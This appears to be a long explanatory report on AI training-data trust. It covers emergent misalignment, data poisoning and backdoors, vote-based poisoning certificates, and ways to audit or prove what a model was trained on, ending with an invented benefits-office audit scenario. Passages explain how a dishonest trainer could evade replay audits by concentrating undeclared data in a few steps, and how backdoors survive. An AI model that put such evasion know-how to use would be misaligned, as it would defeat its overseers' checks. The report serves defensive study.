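Diluting bad training data with good data can still leave a model that behaves badly in settings that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. It then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they asked for each answer in the form of Python code, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

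The same pattern appeared in a model trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model answered the standard questions normally. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip. These models behave much like the backdoored ones in earlier experiments, except that nobody chose a trigger.

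Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model is meant to link the behaviour to that instruction and act normally without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this the leading defence against emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that it greatly reduces bad behaviour on standard tests, but restoring the instruction can bring the behaviour back. After they inoculated models against the Hitler data with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models identified as Hitler nearly every time a prompt combined that instruction with the unusual format. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect.

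The results were better when a model learned from its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, this cut GPT-4.1's rate of misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6% under the original instruction and removed it under similar and opposite instructions. Anthropic's training is probably closer to this setup, so the worst figures may overstate the risk for its models.

### Training on deliberately chosen documents

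In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-chosen training data could improve the behavior of older Claude models at Anthropic. A model trained to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on situations like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the less effective data.

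Other experiments found partial benefits. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models on chosen documents between pretraining and post-training, then trained them on risky advice. The documents cut the rate of misaligned answers from 49% to 21% on the subject of the bad advice, and from 41% to 17% on other subjects. Inoculation prompting lowered the first rate further and the second by about as much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that compared four versions of the pretraining data. Models trained on one version behaved better than the others, but narrow fine-tuning could still make models from all four misaligned.

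Chosen documents can also fail to have their intended effect. *Deep Ignorance* describes adding false accounts of the dangerous biology, written to confuse the model, to the training data. These documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

In December 2026 Lindsey's team at Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, where some documents had broad effects and others did not. Nobody can yet reliably tell from reading a set of documents whether its effects will be broad, so developers have to train a model on the documents and test it in situations unlike the training.

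### A vote that tolerates bad examples

Vetted data are therefore not enough to make a system trustworthy. They may not be necessary either, because a method called partition aggregation gives a mathematical reason to think that some bad examples need not matter.

The road-sign firm could divide its 1,000 photographs into 43 groups, called shards, and train a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns each photograph to a shard based only on that photograph, so adding or removing one photograph affects only one shard. To read a sign, the firm would run all 43 models and use the answer with the most votes.

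Suppose 31 models vote "stop" and 12 vote "speed limit". In the worst case, one poisoned photograph gives an attacker complete control of one model, which can then switch its vote from "stop" to "speed limit". This cuts the lead by two. If V₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer and V₂ the number for the next, k changes leave a lead of at least

V₁ − V₂ − 2k.

The leading answer is safe if its lead after k switches, V₁ − V₂ − 2k, is at least 1, which means V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1. Here the lead is 19, so the answer is safe against up to nine switches. Nine would leave "stop" ahead by 22 votes to 21, but a tenth would reverse the result.

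The firm doesn't need to know whether its folder contains poison or which pictures are bad. If someone added up to nine pictures, the clean folder is at most nine changes away, and models trained on it would have given the same answer. Replacing a picture can count as two changes, because the old picture and the new one may belong to different shards. The guarantee covers one answer at a time, so the firm would have to count the votes again for the next sign.

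The guarantee also does not establish that the answer is right. All 43 models may misread a snow-covered sign because none of them was trained on one. They are also likely to perform poorly in general, since each was trained on only about 23 photographs.

Protecting a language model against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 90% vote for one answer and 10% for another, the developer needs 627 models. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, splitting the 260 billion training tokens 501 ways would leave each model with about 519 million tokens, far too few to train a capable model of that size. The developer would also have to run hundreds of models to answer each question.

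### Certificates for generated text

Generated text makes the vote more complicated, because an attacker who changes one word can influence every word after it. An answer can also be phrased in many harmless ways, so a guarantee that no word will change may be stricter than necessary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning within the permitted amount cannot change the output, and validity means that such poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output.

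Suppose 43 models vote on a banking assistant's next action, and 25 choose to show a balance, 15 to send a statement and three to transfer money. The ten-vote lead guarantees that showing the balance still wins after only up to four changes. But the vote rules out the transfer for up to 11 changes, because the transfer must beat both other actions. An attacker would need at least 12 changes, switching 11 votes from showing the balance and one from sending the statement, which gives the transfer 15 votes and the others 14 each.

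For longer text, the models in Ghitu and Wicker's method can vote on one token at a time or on complete phrases. If they vote on one token at a time, the token with the weakest guarantee limits the guarantee for the whole passage. Voting on phrases is faster, but the votes may split among different wordings of the same answer.

Their largest test used 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. They split the examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion weights on each shard. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the combined system choose another tool, which is about the most that 500 voting models can guarantee. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

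Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Enough processors in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but the system would still need far more computation than one model. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers of each model, the system ran about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

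The guarantees were weaker for open-ended conversation. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, the basic method could guarantee an average of only about six unchanged tokens if one training example was poisoned, and at most half a token if nine were. The models' vote often did better in practice than these guarantees. In one test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, and the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model but only 5.7% of the time on the group. That test used one known attack, so it doesn't guarantee protection against others.

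### When a whole source is bad

A limit on the number of bad examples is little help if one supplier's entire collection is bad, as with text from a teacher that has a hidden trait. Narang and colleagues use sources as the unit instead. They train one model on each supplier's data, combine the models' predictions to write new training answers, and train a fresh model on those. In the simplest version, the score for a possible next token v is

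s(v) = minᵢ πᵢ(v),

where πᵢ(v) is the probability from the model trained on source i. If one model gives "panda" a probability of 40% and another gives it 1%, the score is 1% before the method rescales the scores to add up to 100%.

They tested a related rule, which keeps only the changes that all the sources support and doesn't require anyone to specify which traits to remove. They used two sources that both trained a model to end its answers with a joke. One source also contained number lists from a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and the other contained lists from one with a preference for eagles. The final model kept the joke in 86% of its answers, while its preference for the two animals combined rose by only 0.55 percentage points.

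The method works only if more sources teach the useful behaviour than share any one flaw. In another test, Narang and colleagues required agreement among three of four models. When one model was trained on bad medical advice, the system gave one bad answer out of 80. With two such models it gave 13, and with three it gave 36. A supplier posing as three separate companies could exploit this, so the developer needs reliable records of who supplied what, though it doesn't need to know which suppliers are honest.

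### What remains of the "only if" claim

Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment are compatible with the view that a system is trustworthy only if its data and training are trustworthy, because that view does not claim that good data are enough. The experiments do count against using a clean data audit as proof that a model is safe. They also give defenders of the view a reason to define trustworthy data more broadly, to include which model produced the data and what the examples teach in combination.

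Partition aggregation is a more serious challenge to the part of the claim about data. The road-sign firm can reasonably rely on the 31-to-12 vote as protection against poisoning, even if it suspects that nine of its pictures are poisoned and cannot identify them. But it needs a reason to believe that there are no more than nine. Suppose its records show that no contributor added more than three pictures, and it assumes that at most three contributors are malicious. It can then conclude that at most nine pictures are poisoned without judging any of them. So the firm needs some trustworthy information about the dataset, but it does not need trustworthy examples.

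The part of the claim about training still holds. The certificate assumes that the trainer followed the assignment rule, trained each model only on its own shard and counted the votes honestly. A dishonest trainer could put the same poisoned picture in all 43 shards, and the models might then all give the attacker's answer. The starting weights matter as well. All 500 of Ghitu and Wicker's models began as copies of one pretrained model, and their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A backdoor in the original model could survive in every copy and decide all 500 votes.

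## Whether anyone can establish what a model was trained on

If the road-sign firm trains its own reader and keeps good records, it can be fairly sure what data the reader was trained on and how. A customer who buys the finished reader has to rely on evidence from the seller, which ranges from a written description of the data, which is easy to produce but also easy to fake, to a mathematical proof of every training step, which still takes too much computation to be practical for a large model.

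### Datasheets, manifests and bills of materials

In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about what it contains, how they collected it and what they intended it for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format, and model cards serve a similar purpose for finished models. A datasheet can prevent honest mistakes. If the makers state that every photograph shows the same street in July, a firm using the dataset knows not to rely on it in winter. But the makers are describing their own work, and nothing connects the datasheet to a particular set of files.

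A signed manifest makes that connection. The supplier lists the fingerprint of every file and adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier can also pair up the fingerprints, take a fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the supplier prove that one photograph belongs to a folder of 1,000 by revealing about ten fingerprints and none of the other photographs.

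A bill of materials lists everything that went into a system, including the data. Software companies already keep such lists so they can find every affected program when someone discovers a flaw in a shared component. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have extensions for AI. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue that these extensions do not securely link a dataset to the models trained on it. Their alternative creates signed records for the data, code, settings and weights, and links each record to the ones it came from.

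| Task | SPDX and CycloneDX | TAIBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the training data | Can list datasets and fingerprints, but treat them much like any other file | Signed, versioned entries with source, access time and licence |
| Notice a change to the data | Can hold a fingerprint, but do not tie it to a particular model | Compares signed fingerprints and traces them to the models that used the data |
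| Notice a change to the code or weights | List components, but not which code and data produced which weights | Signed links from code, data and settings to weights |
| Trace a newly found software flaw | To the affected package | To the models that someone trained or ran with that package |

This comparison comes from TAIBOM's own developers. They list detecting data poisoning among its uses, but signed fingerprints cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the data was signed. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean secure here, because the scheme depends on honest data providers and signing authorities. For very large datasets, they suggest signing only a sample, but then someone could alter the rest without invalidating a signature.

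These records also do not show what happened during training. The firm could sign a manifest of 1,000 clean photographs, train on those and 50 others, and publish the weights with every signature valid.

### What audits and practitioners found missing

Even records kept in good faith are often incomplete. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their original sources. On popular hosting sites, the licence was missing more than 70% of the time and error rates exceeded 50%. Their tracing reduced the share of datasets without a stated licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but people had lost it as they copied and combined the datasets.

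Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, found similar gaps inside companies. Between April and June 2026 they interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. One practitioner said that "any data without lineage is not trustable". But participants described teams that each tracked their own data source, model or check, with nobody responsible for the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct before anyone noticed it.

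A participant who worked on large language models said that the team accepted only data with permissive licences or explicit contracts, but that it was impossible to know what was legal at that scale. Others described records that had become harder to interpret. One engineer could not check every label on the team's laser scans of roads, so the team trained a model on the labels and looked for scans on which it made unusually large errors. This found many wrong labels, but the model could also have learned the labellers' consistent mistakes, which the check would then miss. A log entry that marks such data as "checked" is therefore weaker evidence that the labels are correct than it would be if a person had checked them.

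The sample is small and drawn heavily from the car industry, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But it suggests that many developers would struggle to prove what their models learned from, even if they wanted to.

### Proof-of-learning

Stronger evidence has to come from the training run itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) addressed the related question of whether someone who claims to own a model did the work of training it. The owner saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier repeats selected stretches of the run, starting each from one checkpoint and checking whether the result comes close to the next. The paper argued that faking such a record for a stolen model would take as much work as training it. Other researchers soon found ways that took less work, such as starting from weights already close to the stolen ones, or designing training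 examples that pushed the weights towards them. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included several of the original designers, concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set themselves a harder problem. They define a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Suppose a trainer used data D\* to produce weights W\*. If the trainer reports D\* honestly, the verifier must nearly always accept:

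Pr[accept (D\*, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₁.

If the trainer reports any other data D, the verifier must nearly always reject the report, whatever feasible method the trainer used to fake it:

Pr[reject (D, W\*)] ≥ 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. Proof-of-learning only had to catch cheaters who wanted to spend less than an honest trainer. Here, the trainer may have paid for the whole training run and want to hide what data it used.

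Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests that together make cheating harder, but they do not claim to meet this definition. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.

**Fixed data order.** The trainer must derive the random seed for the run from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

H is a fingerprint function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses, which lets them run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later reports a dataset that differs by even a single bit, it will produce a different seed and a completely different order, which will not match the checkpoints. The trainer also cannot design examples to steer the weights, because they must choose the examples before they know what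 the weights will be when each one is used.

This rule should also hinder a trainer who wants to plant a cryptographic backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. The trainer could still try many values of r, but could not choose the random numbers directly.

**Memorisation.** A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

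M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on d.

If the trainer used a batch of data between two checkpoints, M for that data should rise sharply at the later checkpoint and then fall. In a model with 124 million weights, average M was highest at the expected checkpoint, and the pattern was clearer in a model with a billion weights. The pattern seemed weaker near the end of training.

The verifier can also use memorisation scores to estimate how much of the reported data the trainer skipped. Skipped examples should score like held-out ones, and by definition 10% of held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth of held-out scores. If 5% of the reported examples fall in that range, the trainer skipped at most about half of the reported examples.

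**Retraining.** When part of the transcript looks suspicious, the verifier repeats the training from checkpoint W₁ with the reported data and gets weights Ŵ. The verifier then compares Ŵ with the reported next checkpoint, W₂, and requires

‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖) < ε.

The left side is the mismatch as a fraction of how far the weights moved, and ε is the tolerance.

With 1% of the examples, the memorisation and data-order tests use as little as 1.3% of the compute needed for the original training. Retraining one of the 18 segments in the main experiment would add another 5.6%.

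### Where these tests fail

The tests caught several known attacks. In one, the trainer joins the beginning of an innocent run to the end of another run that used secret data. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no sign of having memorised the data that supposedly came before it. If the trainer fills the gap with invented checkpoints, these have not memorised the data they should have either.

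Data secretly added to an otherwise accurately reported training run is harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised undisclosed documents. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more ordinary web text or 5% more computer code to one segment. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed the mismatch.

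Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the smaller addition was about 25 million. At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor would total about 250,000 tokens, about a hundredth as many. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance, and it requires the trainer to show the verifier all the data, code and weights.

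### Repeating a step exactly

The tolerance ε is necessary because computers round nearly every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same training step gives slightly different weights on each. A verifier who has to accept these small differences may also accept small acts of tampering.

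In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of every addition, the order of the data and the way processors combine their results. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way and released the data, a fingerprint for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware, including consumer graphics cards and Apple computers, and should get exactly the same bits.

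Training OPEN-1B took 29.5 days on six machines and ran about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Partly for this reason, the team trained it on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it does worse on standard tests. No single auditor could repeat the whole run on one computer. Each training step covers about 4.7 million tokens, so every 400 billion tokens take about 85,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps.

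Exact replay adds less overhead when the auditor has the same equipment as the trainer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) used matching hardware and software to repeat 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and reproduced every step exactly. The settings that made this possible slowed each training step by 13% to 77%, depending on the model and the length of the text.

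### How many steps to replay

Most verifiers lack the resources to repeat more than a sample of the training steps. The trainer must commit to the whole record with a cryptographic hash before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise the trainer could cheat in the steps that nobody will check.

If the verifier replays each step with probability p, and the trainer used undeclared data in k steps, the chance of catching at least one of them is

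1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 1% and undeclared data spread over 250 steps, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the trainer puts all the undeclared data into a single step, it is 1%.

| Steps with undeclared data | Caught when replaying 1% | Caught when replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | almost 100% |

A dishonest trainer chooses how to spread the data, so the top row matters more than the bottom one. A single step of OPEN-1B covers 4.7 million tokens, more than enough for 250 poisoned documents. Packing them into one step might make the backdoor weaker or less lasting, but a verifier who relies on sampling would need evidence that it does. To have a 90% chance of catching one bad step, the verifier must replay 90% of the run.

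Verifiers can improve their odds of catching tampering by first checking steps where the reported error or change in weights is unusual. Xia and colleagues compared this guided sampling with random checks in a 100-step run, giving each method enough checks for a 90% chance of hitting a tampered step. When five steps used four times the agreed learning rate, guided sampling needed 12 checks instead of 37 and cut the audit time by 49%. When the trainer had skipped five updates, the unusual-looking steps were not the tampered ones, and guided sampling took 38% longer than random checks. The researchers set the number of checks using knowledge of the attack that a real verifier would not have, and neither attack involved undeclared data.

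### Training Witnesses

The methods described so far either miss small additions or require the trainer to store and hand over a great deal of material. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a running record that a trainer can produce during training and a verifier can check cheaply afterwards. A separate program runs beside the training code and does the following at each step:

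1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the optimizer's internal state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It uses the record so far to generate a random number, which decides whether to replay the step. The trainer cannot predict this before committing to the result.
4. If the number selects the step, which happens 1% of the time, the program runs the declared update again and compares the results.
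5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or reorder entries. It uses each signing key only once.

Taking a full fingerprint of billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program uses a smaller sketch. It multiplies each table of weights θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q,

r = θQ,

and takes a fingerprint of r. Imagine a model with only two weights, 3 and 5, and let Q hold the numbers 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch. A cheat could keep it at 5.8 by changing the weights to 7 and 2, but only by altering both. In a real model, a change that leaves the sketch untouched has to alter many weights at once, so checks on a few randomly chosen weights are likely to find it.

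The record also contains fingerprints of every short run of tokens in the data, but not the text itself. A verifier can use them to check whether a particular passage was in the training data or, when the trainer discloses the data and procedure, to confirm that it was not. This could show that a test question had not leaked into training word for word, but it would not rule out a reworded version, which would have different fingerprints.

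Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They also tried to change a small model's outputs without disturbing its sketch, and the system detected every altered model they reported. It did much better than the memorisation method of Choi and colleagues in their tests with secretly added data.

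Liu and Sharma describe the detection of meaningful amounts of poison as nearly certain, but their tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If a trainer concentrates that data in a few steps, detection still depends on the chance that the random replay includes one of them. Liu and Sharma also suggest that a cheat would need about 100 complete training runs to get one past the checks. That figure holds only for someone who tampers with about 460 steps, because each step has a 99% chance of escaping the replay and 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is roughly 1%. Someone who tampers with one step would have a 99% chance of escaping the replay on the first attempt.

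The system also assumes that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify the program that signs the record, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code and hiding its keys inside, a technique called white-box cryptography. This technique has a poor history, and the early design that Liu and Sharma cite was broken within about two years of its presentation. The mathematical guarantee can instead rest on a cryptographic proof that the signing program ran correctly, but the fast version that Liu and Sharma measured uses the scrambled code.

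### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A trainer can use one to show that a model came from a declared algorithm and a committed dataset while keeping the data and weights secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the algorithm does not stay secret, because the verifier needs to know which computation the proof is about.

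The trainer first commits to the data and weights, then rewrites the training computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. The verifier tests a combination of the equations, rather than each one, at points the trainer could not predict, where a false claim would almost certainly fail. One common method checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds of questions, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

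*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows that if the verifier accepts such a proof, then except with negligible probability the trainer did not use a forbidden example, skip or reorder updates, change the agreed settings or exceed a quota on some kind of data. The proof covers every training step, whereas a 1% replay can miss a violation in the steps it doesn't rerun.

The difficulty is how long the proof takes to produce. The figures below come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times show only the rough scale.

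| Computation proved | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training a simple statistical classifier | About 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus an hour to commit |
| One training step of an image network | 10 million weights | 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step of a language model | 3 to 13 billion weights, most of them fixed | 2 to 4 minutes |

The fine-tuning proofs are fast for models of that size because the fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. Each proof still takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving a month-long run on similar equipment would take about 80 years. Some earlier systems saved time by proving only randomly chosen steps, which brings back the weakness of sampling.

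Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran, so a trainer could offer that statement as evidence of a training run. Xia and colleagues note that the verifier then has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area, whereas a zero-knowledge proof depends on mathematical assumptions.

### Proving behaviour instead of history

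Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving the finished model's test score instead. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the range of results they will accept. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor reveals the test text, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The trainer then runs the model on the text and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score.

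The time needed to produce a proof does not depend on how long training took, because the proof covers only one use of the finished model. For a passage of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The trainer must also commit to the model once, which takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. The auditor can check a proof in under half a second. The team calculated these times by adding measurements of separate parts of the computation, run on artificial numbers, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof would cover a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

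This is a private way to run the behavioural tests that the road-sign firm would otherwise run itself, and it has the same limits. Proving the results of 30,000 tests, at 41 to 59 seconds each, would take two to three weeks on one processor, and the tests would still be unlikely to include a secret trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance. An auditor can also check whether the model predicts a suspected training passage unusually well, but that would be statistical evidence that the passage was in the training data, not proof.

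### Known data can still be bad data

If proofs became easy to produce and every trainer supplied one, a verifier would know exactly which data a model had learned from, but would still have to judge whether those data were good. Donaghy and colleagues say that a perfect audit does not remove a model's biases, although the auditor does learn which data they could have come from. Xia and colleagues say that ReplayAudit does not cover harmful data that the trainer properly declared. If the 250 poisoned documents are in the published dataset, every training step will replay perfectly and the resulting model will still contain the backdoor.

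The proof would still be useful after someone discovered the poisoned documents. It would show which models had trained on them, and the developers could not plausibly deny it. It could also confirm a claim that a model had not trained on a particular source, which testing cannot do with the same confidence.

A proof of what a model was trained on could not reveal what the data lacked. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed practitioners, one of whom worked with crash records from a fleet of vehicles. The most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still be missing the worst 10%, which by this person's account cause 95% of fatal accidents. Even a flawless proof would confirm only that a model had trained on exactly the records the team had, not that those records included the deadliest crashes.

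## How provenance checks and testing can be run as one regime

Many of the checks described so far depend on one another. Replaying a training run proves little if the trainer can still change the data, and a clean scan gives little assurance if the trainer could have edited the weights. An organisation that wants both kinds of evidence has to plan for them before training starts.

In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a public benefits office wants a language model to read housing benefit applications and recommend whether to pay, refuse or ask for more documents. It hires a contractor to fine-tune a downloaded model on 64,000 examples. The office supplies 60,000 past decisions, and the contractor adds 4,000 worked examples that it treats as a trade secret. The contractor uses LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the original weights, and runs 1,000 steps of 64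 examples each. The office fears accidental errors that would deny people money they are owed, and a trigger phrase that would get fraudulent applications paid.

### Before training

The office starts by writing a data policy that lists the permitted sources, limits the contractor's own examples to 4,000, and bans text from any model the office has not approved, because such text can carry hidden traits. The policy also names the exact model the contractor must start from and the kinds of applicant the data must cover, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes. A policy rules nothing out by itself, but every later check compares the project with it, so those checks can miss whatever it omits. If nobody thinks of people who have just left prison, they may be missing from both the training data and the tests.

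The contractor then publishes a fingerprint of all 64,000 examples, including the secret ones. This exposes any later swap, but not poison already in the data. Replay and any later claim that a particular case was absent from the training data both depend on this fingerprint.

Reviewers vet the data after the contractor has committed to it, so they know they are reading what the model will learn from. If they reject anything, the contractor removes it and publishes a new fingerprint. The office supplies the random numbers for training only after that, which stops the contractor from choosing numbers that would hide a backdoor.

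Vetting works much better on a dataset this small than on pretraining text, where spot checks would rarely find 250 poisoned documents. If 250 of the 64,000 examples are poisoned, reviewers who read 1,000 at random have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. But they may not recognise it, and if they would notice only one poisoned example in ten, the chance of catching any falls to 32%. If all 250 are among the contractor's 4,000 secret examples, and the office may read only its own examples, the chance is zero. The contract should therefore let an independent reviewer read all the secret examples in confidence.

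### During training

The contractor records fingerprints at every step. Because a dishonest contractor could invent the whole record, someone has to repeat some of the steps and compare the results.

The contractor could fit 250 undeclared examples into four steps, and a reviewer who replays a random 10% of the run would have only a 34% chance of catching any of them. Replaying all 1,000 steps avoids relying on chance. It takes roughly as much computing as the original fine-tuning, which is practical here but would not be for pretraining. The reviewer who read the secret examples could do the replay, ideally on the same type of equipment so that the results match exactly.

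After a full replay, the office knows that the weights came from the committed examples, the agreed code and its own random numbers. It still doesn't know whether the examples contain poison that the reviewers missed, or whether the downloaded model already had a backdoor, so scans and tests have to check for both.

### A proof tied to the data policy

If the contractor refuses to let anyone replay the run, it could supply a zero-knowledge proof instead. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that ties such a proof to a data policy. It works in five stages:

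1. **Commit.** The trainer takes a fingerprint of each example together with its source, licence and preparation method, and combines the fingerprints into one. The trainer also publishes fingerprints of the starting weights and of the policy, which includes the training settings.
2. **Sample.** An agreed seed determines the batches. Alternatively, the trainer keeps the choice of examples secret and proves only that they belong to the committed dataset.
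3. **Prove each update.** The trainer proves that each step used permitted examples and changed the LoRA weights as the policy prescribes.
4. **Combine.** The system merges the proofs of all the steps into one.
5. **Verify.** The customer checks the final proof against the published fingerprints.

The policy can set a ceiling on each category of data. In symbols, the proof establishes that

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ,

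where eₜ marks the examples used at step t, M assigns each example to its categories, and γ lists the ceilings. The benefits office could use this to enforce its limit of 4,000 contractor examples without reading any of them. But the proof relies on the category labels that somebody attached before training. It cannot detect a poisoned example with a respectable label, so it can replace replay but not vetting.

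On a server with up to four large graphics processors, producing the proof took 16.8 seconds per step for a small LoRA addition and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, so the office's 1,000 steps would take about five hours with the smaller addition and nine with the larger. Doubling the length of the training texts, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, raised the time for the small addition to 40 seconds per step, and keeping the choice of examples secret added about 6%. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

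The proved models' perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, was 2.2% to 3.0% higher than that of ordinary models, because the system rounds numbers and approximates some calculations. When the researchers deliberately used a learning rate other than the declared one, the proof failed, as it should.

These timings are hard to compare with others because the paper names neither the base model nor its size. It also reports proofs for 10,000-step passes through the data, although one pass through its main training set would take only about 3,100 steps at the batch size it describes. *VeriLoRA* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate. On a single processor, its proofs took 122 seconds per step for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. At those speeds, proving the office's run would take about one and a half to three days, which is still practical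 for a model that may stay in use for a year.

The benefits office should also ask for a proof it can keep, because it may need to show its evidence to a court or a regulator years later. Liang and colleagues point out that with one earlier system, DPproof, the auditor has to stay online throughout and receives no certificate at the end.

### After training

The contractor publishes a fingerprint of the finished weights before anyone assembles the test. The office then collects 3,000 new applications, and two caseworkers who had no part in labelling the training data decide each one independently. If the model wrongly refuses none of the 3,000 applications, the office can be 95% confident that the model wrongly refuses fewer than one application in 1,000.

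These applications are new, but many households apply again every year with nearly the same details. The office therefore uses the committed list of examples to remove those households from the test. This step is only as reliable as the evidence from the replay or the proof that the list is complete. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* leaves its own evaluation data outside the proof, so a customer using that system would have to make this check separately.

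The office can learn little about small groups from this test. If one applicant in 500 has just left prison, the 3,000 cases will include about six of them, and six correct answers cannot rule out a failure rate of 39%. The office needs a separate test for any small group it is worried about. The test will also probably miss a secret trigger phrase, because ordinary applications are unlikely to contain one.

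For that, the office runs scans that compare the fine-tuned model with the downloaded one. The replay has already ruled out tampering by the contractor, so a clean result is stronger evidence. The comparison may still miss a flaw that both models share.

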